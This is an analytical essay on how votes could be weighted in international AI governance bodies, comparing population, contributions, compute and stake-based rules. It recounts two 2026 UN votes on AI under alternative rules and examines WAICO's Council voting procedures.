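weight = (share of population + share of contributions + share of membership) ÷ 3

The last share is 1/193, or 0.52%, for each of the 193 members. The table uses Worldometer's populations for 2026 and the UN's budget assessments for 2025 to 2027.

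| State | Population | Contributions | Membership | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.0% | 20.0% | 0.52% | 12.5% |
| United States | 4.2% | 22.0% | 0.52% | 8.9% |
| India | 17.8% | 1.1% | 0.52% | 6.5% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.52% | 0.17% |

China has the most weight by a wide margin because it has a large population and pays a large assessment. India has more than four times as many people as the United States but less weight, because its low income per person keeps its assessment small. The formula therefore restores some of the advantage that wealthy countries lose when votes are based on population. The General Assembly caps every member's assessment at 22%, and without the cap the United States would pay more and have more weight.

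The membership share guarantees every state at least 0.17% of the votes. Together, the 37 microstates would have about 6.5%, the same as India. India would have 37 times as many votes as Tuvalu, compared with about 90 times in the IMF. The microstates' combined share would be a third of what it is in the General Assembly, but still far larger than under most weighted voting rules.

The main difference from Hudson's rule is that strength on one measure can make up for weakness on another. Suppose each of the following groups opposes a proposal and everyone else supports it, with two-thirds needed to pass:

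| Opponents | Result under the Binding Triad | Share of Schwartzberg votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Fails on contributions | 21%, so it passes |
| China and India | Fails on population | 19%, so it passes |
| 65 least populous states | Fails on number of states | about 12%, so it passes |

Even the United States, China and India together would have only 28% of the Schwartzberg votes, too few to block a decision. Averaging the three criteria therefore makes decisions much easier to reach, but it reassures the largest states much less. The formula is also less transparent than it seems, because giving each criterion a third of the weight is a political choice. A small country would want membership to count for more, while a large contributor would want more weight on contributions.

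Nobody has adopted either proposal, so neither has a record to judge by. Using either for binding votes in the General Assembly would require a Charter amendment, which any permanent member of the Security Council could block. A new organization would not need an amendment, but its founders would still have to decide whether contributions mean dues assessed or dues paid. Counting only money paid would take votes away from a government as soon as it withheld its dues.

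### A chamber for host states

An AI treaty could give its host states a chamber of their own, and the wording of the voting rule would determine how many of them it took to block a decision. At the Seabed Authority, an ordinary decision fails if a majority of a chamber opposes it. Under that rule, a chamber of the United States and China could block a decision only if both opposed it. If the treaty instead required a majority of the chamber to vote in favor, each would have a veto. With four hosts in the chamber, blocking would take three votes under the first wording and two under the second.

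A larger chamber therefore makes it harder for one host to act alone, but the United States and China would see that neither could count on the votes of, say, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. They might accept that risk in votes on technical standards but refuse it in votes on inspections.

The AI body could approve inspections under the rule the Seabed Authority uses for mining applications. A technical committee would recommend an inspection, which would go ahead unless two-thirds of the board, including a majority in every chamber, voted to stop it. The hosts couldn't block an inspection without support from other members. The hosts would have to accept this rule when they signed the treaty, and they would fight hard over who sat on the committee.

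The same default would be risky for licensing. If developers needed permission to train a very capable model, training would be approved whenever the board could not agree to stop it. The Seabed Authority's founders chose automatic approval partly to reassure mining investors. An AI body concerned with safety would have reason to let inspections proceed by default but require a vote in favor before granting a license.

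## What could count as a stake in AI

Votes on AI could be shared out in opposite ways depending on what counts as a stake. A contribution stake is a claim to votes based on what a member puts in, such as data centers, chips or money, while an exposure stake is based on how much a decision can help or harm a member's people. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. Counting contributions would therefore give most of the votes to a few host states and chip suppliers, whereas counting exposure would give most of them to the other countries.

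### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They define a stake as the difference a decision makes to how well someone's life goes. It is not mainly about money, and strong feelings do not increase it. They treat equal votes as a special case, appropriate when people have roughly equal stakes, as citizens do in a national election. They think a town's residents should decide purely local matters because outsiders have little at stake.

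Their formal argument gives each person i a weight in the choice between options x and y:

weight = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Here Iᵢ(x) measures how well option x serves person i's interests, and f can give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winning side always has more to gain than the losing side has to lose.

In the earlier example of an inspection scheme, three states would gain 1 unit each and two would lose 4 each. The scheme would pass 3 to 2 if each state had one vote, but fail 8 to 3 if votes were weighted by stake.

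Brighouse and Fleurbaey respond to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes this precisely would already know the best option. They answer that a body can know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This answer works for a town deciding on a road but less well for frontier AI, because governments disagree about how large the stakes are. A government that expects AI to be an ordinary industry and one that fears human extinction would assign very different weights to every state.

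Weighting votes by stake could also give the wealthy more votes, since the owner of a $50 billion data center has a lot to lose from regulation. Angell and Huseby (2020) reply in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that the amount of money at stake does not determine how strong an interest is. A small group of poor people who would lose a place central to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire who would lose a large investment. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

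### If everyone could be harmed

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asks instead who should have a vote at all. He argues that including only the people a law binds is too narrow. A fishing quota, for example, binds domestic fishermen but also affects foreign ones. The electorate can't consist of the people a decision actually affects either, because who is affected depends on what the electorate decides. Goodin concludes that it should include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Since almost anything could reach the agenda, the ideal would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts that this is impossible and suggests that international law compensate affected outsiders instead.

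The conclusion seems absurd for fishing quotas, but much less so for AI systems that could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic, because the harm could reach any country. Compensation would also be worthless after the worst outcomes.

If a disaster could kill anyone, each person has about the same amount to lose from it, so weighting votes by exposure is roughly the same as weighting them by population. But people in host states would also bear the burden of preventing it. If the United States were the only host, for example, a limit on AI training might reduce everyone's risk equally but take jobs and income from Americans. There are 349 million Americans among 8.3 billion people. Their combined net loss would outweigh everyone else's gain only if each American lost more than about 24 times as much from the limit as they gained from the lower risk. That is plausible if the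 risk is tiny and implausible if it is large, so a dispute over vote weights would quickly turn into a dispute over how dangerous AI is.

Most decisions of an AI body would affect people less equally than this. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) defends one person, one vote for bodies that handle a wide range of matters, because people with little at stake in one matter will have more at stake in another. Stakes may not balance out this way in a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, and an AI body seems closer to a water board than to a parliament. But Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their stakes if asked to report them.

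Giving every voter the same number of points to divide among the year's decisions would discourage them from exaggerating their stakes, since points used on one decision can't be used on another. Angell and Huseby reject equal totals because they think someone with a lot at stake in many decisions should have more weight in all of them. The scheme would also achieve little in a body that made only two or three major decisions a year.

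### The case for counting compute

Host states can argue that no limit on frontier AI will work without them. If the United States ignores a limit on training runs, the limit will achieve little, however many other states voted for it. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, asks why a country would defer to an international AI inspectorate when it and a few allies can already set standards and write export controls. He points to American, Dutch and Japanese control of the chip supply chain, which gives those countries little reason to hand decisions to a larger body.

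Compliance would also burden hosts more than most other members, which would give up nothing. Hosts' companies would have to delay products and open their data centers to foreign inspectors, who might leak trade secrets. Hosts also have most of the engineers who understand the systems, so a body that routinely outvoted hosts might adopt rules that were useless or easy to evade.

This is a good case for giving hosts some protection, but a weaker one for giving them extra votes. If a rule depends on a host's cooperation, the host needs a way to refuse, and a veto or a chamber can provide that without letting the host impose decisions on others. The cost of compliance is a form of exposure, so a scheme based on exposure can already count it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that experts should have influence by persuading voters rather than by having extra votes, because technical knowledge gives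 nobody a right to represent other people's interests.

They also count threats as an illegitimate source of power, and add this power to a person's formal power before comparing the total with the person's stakes. On this view, a host that already gets its way by threatening to leave should have fewer votes than its stakes alone would justify. They concede that this adjustment is unrealistic, and no host would sign a treaty that included it.

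### Who would control the regulator

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If votes followed those shares, the United States could alone pass any proposal that needed a simple majority or two-thirds. The other members' votes could never affect the outcome, as was the case for Luxembourg in 1958. With a threshold of three-quarters, the United States would need another 3% of the votes, and the other members together could still pass nothing without the United States.

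China would have very little reason to join on these terms. If it stayed out, weighting votes by compute would fail by its defenders' own standard, because the body would lack one of the two states whose cooperation it most needs.

A larger objection is that the states creating the risk would control the body meant to limit it. On the IAEA's board, by contrast, the advanced states hold a minority of the votes. Defenders can reply that the US government has good reason to be careful, because Americans would die in an AI disaster too. But the United States has 4% of the world's people, so a government that considered only its own citizens would ignore 96% of the possible deaths while counting most of the profits of the leading AI companies.

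### Where the compute is

Epoch's latest estimates rely mainly on customs records. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so trade data can show where they go next. In the first half of 2026, the United States acquired 78% of new AI compute. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relied more on less powerful chips. A treaty that allocated votes in proportion to chips would give China nearly twice as many votes as one that allocated them in proportion to compute.

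Epoch had earlier estimated the American share of frontier capacity at about 75% at the end of 2025. If an AI body allocated votes by frontier capacity and required three-quarters of them to pass a proposal, the United States might be able to pass proposals alone under that estimate, but not under the newer one of 72%.

China's share is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total. If the rest of that total is right, a share estimated at 10% could be anywhere from about 8% to about 14%, depending on how much was smuggled. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded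 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Counting data centers directly leaves larger gaps. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch had identified more than 60 very large sites by July 2026, with three of the top 60 in China. The identified sites' combined capacity, including unfinished sites, equaled only about 27% of the compute already in use worldwide. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese systems as a lower bound and leaves China out of its chart of planned expansion because it lacks information.

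Researchers at Oxford instead counted the "regions", or groups of data centers, where cloud companies rent out AI chips. TIME reports that China had more of these regions than the United States, although the most advanced chips were highly concentrated in the United States. The researchers could not count the chips because cloud companies keep the numbers secret. Region counts show which countries have any AI compute, but they would be a poor basis for votes, since a region with a few old chips counts as much as one with 100,000 new ones.

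### Territory, ownership and use

A company may own data centers outside its home country. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other American companies own some of the rest, so the United States has at least 71% by ownership and about 72% by territory.

The choice between the two measures matters much more to smaller hosts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build data centers. Microsoft runs AI data centers in the Emirates. Counting by territory would credit the chips in them to the Emirates, while counting by ownership would credit them to the United States.

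Both governments have some control over such a site. The Emirates can keep inspectors out, while the United States can restrict chip exports and give orders to Microsoft. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, caution that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations shows that a government is in control. Territory seems the better measure for votes on inspections, because inspectors need the consent of the state they enter. A rule on which models a company may train depends more on the government that can regulate the company.

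The company using the chips can be from yet another country. Epoch AI notes that current American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, with some restrictions. If a Chinese company trained a model on American-owned chips in Malaysia, the computing power would add to Malaysia's votes if counted by territory, to America's if counted by ownership, and to China's if counted by use.

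### Other measures of contribution

Votes could instead depend on a state's role in the chip supply chain, which would include states with few data centers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that chips from a single foundry in Taiwan provide almost all the computing power behind AI models. Taiwan is not a UN member, and Beijing would almost certainly refuse to join a body that gave Taiwan votes as a state.

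Dividing credit among the other suppliers would be hard too. Epoch AI tracks three critical components: advanced wafers, the packaging that joins chips together, and high-bandwidth memory. Nobody can make a leading AI chip without all three, so each supplier can claim that the whole product depends on it. If several suppliers are each indispensable, the Shapley-Shubik index gives them equal power whatever their sales. Liu and Turobov divide the full supply chain into 14 layers with 137 elements, so negotiators would have many contributions to argue over.

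Counting only the compute that leading developers use would reflect the risk better than counting all compute, because Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to those developers. Its estimates cover five top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. All five are American companies or belong to one, so votes based on this group would exclude China. Negotiators would also have to decide whether Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, counts as British or American.

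The simplest measure is money paid into the body's budget, but this would make votes very cheap. Curl estimates that an AI organization enforcing standards would cost between $50 million and $500 million a year. Even at the top of that range, a rich government could buy a majority of the votes for about $250 million a year.

Curl suggests keeping dues separate from votes. The International Maritime Organization sets dues by the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization sets them by each member's share of trade, so states that benefit more pay more. CERN's members pay different amounts but have one vote each. An AI body could charge hosts according to their compute without giving them extra votes. Curl advises capping each member's dues and guarding against manipulation.

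### What states would do to gain votes

Allocating votes by compute would reward states for building more, but gaining votes this way would be expensive. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch. A year of that spending buys about 70% of the world's compute in place at the end of that year at the growth rate in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, or 60% at the slower rate for quarterly sales in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Buying 1% of the total therefore costs roughly $14 billion to $17 billion.

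Few governments would spend that much for votes alone. The extra votes could still tip a decision that a government was already close to making, such as whether to subsidize a large data center.

Exaggerating computing capacity would cost a state much less than building it. The state could declare idle chips, obsolete chips or sites that exist only on paper. A commercial ranking, TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million in July 2026, and so about 22 million at the end of 2025. The ranking probably includes data centers that nobody had built yet.

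Weighting votes by compute could also help inspectors, because a state that wanted votes would have to reveal its chips, including smuggled ones. But if the same declaration led to limits or higher dues, states would have a reason to hide chips. Either way, the body would need to check the numbers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses methods for verifying where chips are. Export control officials want these methods for catching smugglers, and an AI body could use them to allocate votes.

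### Caps, floors and reviews

If an AI body stopped all members from adding compute, it would also freeze their shares of the vote, and the United States would keep 72% for as long as the limit lasted. India or Brazil would have good reason to oppose any limit until it had built more, even if it thought the limit was wise. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar problem. It fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw.

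Without a limit on compute, voting weights based on it could shift quickly. Epoch AI notes that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, now have only marginal roles in AI computing. If the United States continued to acquire 78% of new compute, its share of the total would rise from 72% to about 76% in a year. If proposals needed three-quarters of the vote, the United States would then no longer need a partner to pass them, even though the rules had not changed.

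A treaty could cap each member's share of the votes, or set a floor by dividing some of the votes equally. The table applies both to a body with 193 members and a two-thirds threshold, with rounded shares:

| Rule | United States | China | Other 191 members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by compute only | 72% | 10% | 18% | The United States can pass a proposal alone |
| 5.5% of votes divided equally | 68% | 9% | 22% | The United States can pass a proposal alone |
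| 50% of votes divided equally | 36% | 5% | 58% | The United States has a veto |
| No member above 20% of all votes | 20% | 20% | 60% | The United States and China can block together |

Dividing as small a share of the votes equally among members as the IMF does would change almost nothing, because compute is far more concentrated than IMF quotas. The United States would keep its veto until about 54% of all votes were divided equally, which would leave compute to determine less than half.

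A cap would have a much larger effect. China has about a seventh of the United States' compute, but it would get the same number of votes, because it would also reach the cap once the American votes above the cap went to other members. The cap would also create a loophole, because the United States would lose no votes if its companies put a new data center in an allied country, while the ally would gain about three percentage points of the votes for each 1% of the world's compute it added.

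Scheduled reviews could keep the weights up to date, but the IMF's experience suggests that members who benefit from old shares will block new ones. The treaty could remove that advantage by specifying what happens if a review fails. For example, the compute-based votes could expire after three years unless members agreed on new figures, leaving one vote per state until they did. A host with a shrinking share would then lose votes by blocking the review. But small states would gain from a failed review, so the treaty would also have to prevent them from blocking one.

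## Two UN votes on AI recounted under other rules

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In November one of the Assembly's committees approved a Russian text on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Each state had one vote both times. Weighting the votes by money or compute would have reversed some of the results.

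### Forty scientists

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, adopting its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked them for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year summarizing existing research on AI (UN General Assembly, 2025). Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all states engage on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity", as Newsday reported.

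The February vote decided only who would sit on the panel. Guterres had recommended 40 people, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The arguments are in the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and a related series of talks, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

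Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the bloc welcomed the list and recalled that it had always wanted a selection based on merit, with regional and academic diversity. Among the other supporters, Britain asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, and China wanted the panel to prioritize helping countries build their own capacity.

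Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained over Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The panel started work despite the American objection. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its members met in Madrid in April and scheduled the launch of a preliminary report for July 1.

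### A Russian text about the same panel

The November vote took place in the Second Committee, where all Assembly members discuss economic and financial matters. Russia's draft supported the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). The newspaper Kommersant (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and quotes a passage from the draft calling for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

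Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, described the text as a stand against the monopolization of AI by a small group of companies and states. According to the online newspaper Vek (2026), he said it called for wider access for developing countries and excluded military AI. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology.

The opponents gave other reasons, which EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarizes. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies. The European Union said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Some developing countries had doubts too.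 Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries lacked secured funding to take part meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

Many governments therefore voted for the panel in February and against a text supporting it in November.

Reports differ on the number of abstentions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives 42, as do the other Russian reports that quote Chumakov. EconoTimes gives 47 and cites a UN press release. The higher figure is very probably right because it fits the turnout in two of the committee's other votes. With 47 abstentions, 183 states took part in the AI vote, but with 42, only 178 did. The vote on sand and dust storms, which EconoTimes reports alongside the AI vote, had 183 participants,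 and the vote on trade had 184.

The committee's approval is a recommendation to the full Assembly, which Sputnik reported was due to vote in December. The Assembly usually votes on the Second Committee's texts in the middle or second half of that month. If it decided to require a two-thirds majority, as it once did over China's seat, the same votes would defeat the draft, since 79 is only 58% of 136. But that decision would itself need a majority, so if all 79 of the draft's supporters voted against it, the 57 opponents would need 23 of the 47 abstainers to join them.

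### How to count the votes again

The UN's summary of the February meeting names the four states that voted no or abstained but does not list the 117 that voted yes. Euronews (2026) reported that Russia, China and European allies were in favor, and Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU. The recount therefore treats China, Russia and the EU's 27 members as supporters and assigns the other 88 yes votes to the states with the least weight under each rule. This gives a minimum for the supporters' share, and their real share was probably much higher.

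For November, the EconoTimes account points to 36 of the 57 opponents: the EU's 27 members, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay. These 36 give a minimum for the opponents' total, but the account identifies too few supporters to give a useful minimum for theirs. An exact count will be possible because the United Nations lists the Second Committee's votes by country for each session.

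The recounts weight each country's vote by Worldometer's population figures for 2026, IMF votes as of April 2025, or Epoch AI's estimates of compute, which give the United States 72% and China 10%. Cuba, North Korea and Monaco have no IMF votes because they are not members.

Abstentions and absences need a rule of their own:

- With simple majorities, only yes and no votes count, as in the Assembly.
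- Under the EU's test and the IMF's 85% threshold, only yes votes count, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.
- With a veto for the five permanent members of the Security Council, each state has one vote, but a no from any of the five defeats the proposal. An abstention does not.

Percentages in the table are shares of the world total, or of all IMF votes, unless marked otherwise.

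| Rule | Panel appointments, February | Russian draft, November | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state (actual) | Passes, 117 to 2 | Passes, 79 to 57 | Nobody |
| Population | Passes, at least 28% to 4% | Unsettled, at least 13% against | Nobody |
| Square root of population | Passes, at least 33% to 3% | Unsettled, at least 18% against | Nobody |
| IMF votes, simple majority | Passes, at least 36% to 17% | Fails, at least 58% against | Nobody |
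| IMF votes, 85% threshold | Fails | Fails | United States |
| Compute | Fails, 72% against | Fails, at least 72% against | United States |
| EU test: 55% of states with 65% of people | Unsettled: 61% of states, with 28% to 93% of people | Fails, 41% of states | Nobody |
| Double majority of states and compute | Fails on compute | Fails on compute | United States |
| Veto for permanent members | Fails | Fails | China, France, Russia, Britain, United States |

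If every member voted, no two states could block a proposal under any of the rules marked "Nobody". India and China come closest, with almost 35% of the world's people.

### When the United States votes almost alone

In February only Paraguay voted with the United States against the appointments. The two countries have about 356 million people, so the appointments pass easily under both population rules. They also pass by a simple majority of IMF votes, because the EU's members alone have more votes than the United States.

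If votes had been weighted by compute, the supporters, who won 117 to 2, would have lost. The result would have been the same however the other 192 members had voted. Also requiring a majority of states would not have helped the supporters, because they already had that majority and still lacked a majority of compute.

If a treaty divided some of the votes equally and the rest by compute, the equal part would have to be large to reverse this result. The 117 supporters had at least China's 10% of compute and at most the 28% outside the United States. With 10%, they would have won only if the treaty had divided at least 51% of all votes equally, and with 28%, at least 42%. By comparison, the IMF divides 5.5% of its votes equally.

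A separate chamber for the two main host states, the United States and China, could have given them a say and still let the appointments pass. Under the Seabed Authority's wording, a chamber blocks a decision only if a majority of its members oppose it, so the United States could not have blocked the appointments alone, and China supported them. The United States could have blocked them if the treaty instead required a majority of the chamber to vote in favor.

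A consensus rule would have produced a similar split. The American objection alone would normally have stopped the appointments, but they would have passed under the International Renewable Energy Agency's statute, which allows up to two objections.

### When rich countries vote together

The two proposals would have had opposite results under IMF voting weights because the United States had more allies in November. The 36 identified opponents of the Russian draft hold 58% of IMF votes but represent about 13% of the world's people, so the draft would have lost even if every other IMF member had supported it.

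If votes are weighted by money, other states can therefore outvote the largest contributor when it is isolated, but a united group of rich countries can defeat a majority of states. If votes are weighted by compute, the United States decides the outcome in both cases. This gives host states other than the United States a good reason to prefer financial weights to compute weights, even though the IMF's formula also favors rich countries.

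The November result by population depends mainly on China and India, whose votes the reports do not give. If China voted yes and India did not vote no, the 21 unidentified opponents would need a combined population of about 800 million to defeat the text, which seems unlikely. If India voted no, the text could easily fail. If both abstained, countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria could decide the result.

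Under the square-root rule, the result depends less on China and India, which together would have about 9% of the votes. The identified opponents would have 18%, because the rule favors the EU's many small and medium-sized states. The draft could still pass, but its supporters would need a broader coalition.

### What absence would cost

The 72 states that missed the February vote had no effect on the result because the Assembly does not count absences. Under the EU's test, their absence could have defeated the appointments even if no state had voted no.

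The four states known to have voted no or abstained have about 5% of the world's people. Under the test, non-supporters can have up to 35%, so the appointments would have passed only if the 72 absent states had no more than about 30%. India alone has nearly 18%. The appointments would probably have passed if India voted yes and failed if it was absent, because the limit for the other 71 absent states would then have been about 12%. Small delegations tend to miss more votes than large ones, which makes it more likely that the appointments would have passed.

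The November draft would certainly have failed, even if its supporters represented most of humanity, because it needed the support of 107 states and had 79.

If an AI body counted only yes votes, a government could avoid offending a host state by staying away from a vote to inspect it, and its absence would still help the host. This is a strong argument for counting only votes cast when deciding whether to open an inspection, even if the body uses the stricter yes-vote count to adopt new obligations.

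### Eleven very small states

The microstates did not decide the February vote. Even if all 37 voted yes, the appointments would still have passed by 80 votes to 39 had they all voted no instead.

Microstates could have mattered in the November vote. If 11 supporters had changed sides, the vote would have been tied at 68 to 68, and a tied proposal fails in committee. The 11 least populous UN members have fewer than half a million people between them. The reports do not show how most microstates voted, so we cannot say that they carried the Russian draft. But the margin was small enough that a government willing to pay for votes could have considered buying them.

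Under the EU's test, microstates could also have decided the February result. The appointments had the support of 117 states, only 10 more than required, so they would have failed if any 11 of those states had stayed away, whatever their populations.

The 37 microstates have a much smaller share of the votes under the other rules. Together they have 0.15% by population, less than 2% at the IMF and almost none by compute. The square-root rule gives them more, about 2.2%, roughly the same as the United States.

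### Votes that bound nobody

Neither proposal required a government to change its laws or admit inspectors. The United States lost the February vote 117 to 2 but gave up only some influence over a panel that only writes reports. Supporters also risked little by voting yes. A vote on stopping a training run would have put much more pressure on both sides, including American allies that host compute or depend on American chips.

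Governments would also have bargained differently under another rule. If votes had been weighted by compute, supporters would have needed American agreement before proposing any names. They might have offered a different list or a narrower mandate, or never asked for a vote. Under the EU's test, they would have worked harder to get the absent states to attend. A recount holds these choices fixed, so it can show what result a rule gives for a particular division among states, but not whether that division would have occurred under that rule.

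The November vote is an especially weak guide to what governments would accept in substance, because many objections concerned procedure and Russia was the sponsor. In March 2024 the Assembly had adopted an American-sponsored resolution on AI without a vote. A different sponsor or another month of negotiation might have changed the November tally more than any new set of voting weights would.

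## Voting rules written or proposed for international AI bodies

On July 16, 2026, 29 governments signed a treaty in Shanghai that created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and gave each member one vote. The best-known proposals for building advanced AI jointly would instead give votes to funders. Both kinds of rule leave gaps that could change the outcome of a vote.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

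*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, an office that represents European standards bodies in China, lists eight countries that signed soon after the first 29. These 37 include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa, but not India, any EU member or any G7 country. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half the world's people, but the share is about 40% based on Worldometer's figures. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

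The treaty covers only civilian AI. According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras, WAICO's functions include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, providing training, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Nothing in his account suggests that WAICO could inspect data centers.

A Council of all the members makes the decisions. Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members must attend, and the Council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't do so "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

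| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only a quorum attends | Yes votes needed if everyone attends | No votes that block if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras writes that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, but 13 is only 65% of 20, so 14 are needed. He makes the same mistake when he gives a single vote as the figure for a body of three members, because one vote out of two is only half. Both figures would be right if one member abstained and the Council, like the General Assembly, ignored abstentions, because 13 votes out of 19 are enough, as is one out of one.

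Fewer than half the members can therefore pass a decision when attendance is poor. The 18 least populous countries on SESEC's list together have about 170 million people, roughly an eighth of China's population. Microstates matter much less here than in the General Assembly because the list includes only two, Brunei and Dominica.

### Starting with three members

The treaty enters into force after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify it on November 6. The Chinese foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. On November 18 the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its diplomats to notify China. If those are the first two approvals, the treaty needs one more to enter into force.

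With three members, any two could then decide for all of them. The early decisions are important because the Council still has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, set the scale of dues and define its chair's powers. It also approves new members. Governments that take two years to ratify may find all of this settled. The International Atomic Energy Agency's founders avoided the problem by requiring 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five nuclear states. China presumably preferred a quick start, and it can still avoid the problem by delaying the main decisions until more members join.

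WAICO's members have equal votes but pay different dues. The Council will set each member's contribution by its class in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. WAICO can accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organization's purposes. So when few members attend, 18 could accept a large gift from an AI company over the objections of eight others.

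### Would China dominate it?

Xinhua quoted President Xi Jinping calling WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the treaty follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". In November the ministry's spokesman said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and on building the abilities of developing countries.

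In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 describes WAICO as one of several parallel institutions led by Beijing. He expects it to normalize Chinese approaches to AI, including state control of information, so that members then promote them in more influential forums. Veronika Blablová, a CEIAS researcher, thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents the Council adopts.

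The voting rule offers these critics little support. China has one vote in 38 and, if the Council cannot reach consensus, needs 12 other members to block a decision at a full meeting. If votes were allocated by population, China would have about 42% of them and could veto any decision that required two-thirds. Allocating them by compute would give it a far larger share, since no other member has nearly as many chips.

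The critics worry mainly about sources of Chinese influence that voting rules don't affect. China proposed the organization and hosts its headquarters in Shanghai, and many members want things from it that China is best placed to supply. Xi has already promised training for developing countries and an AI system for weather warnings. A government that depends on China for models and engineers will hesitate to vote against it, even when all members have equal votes. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. A good test would be whether the Council ever adopts something that China opposes.

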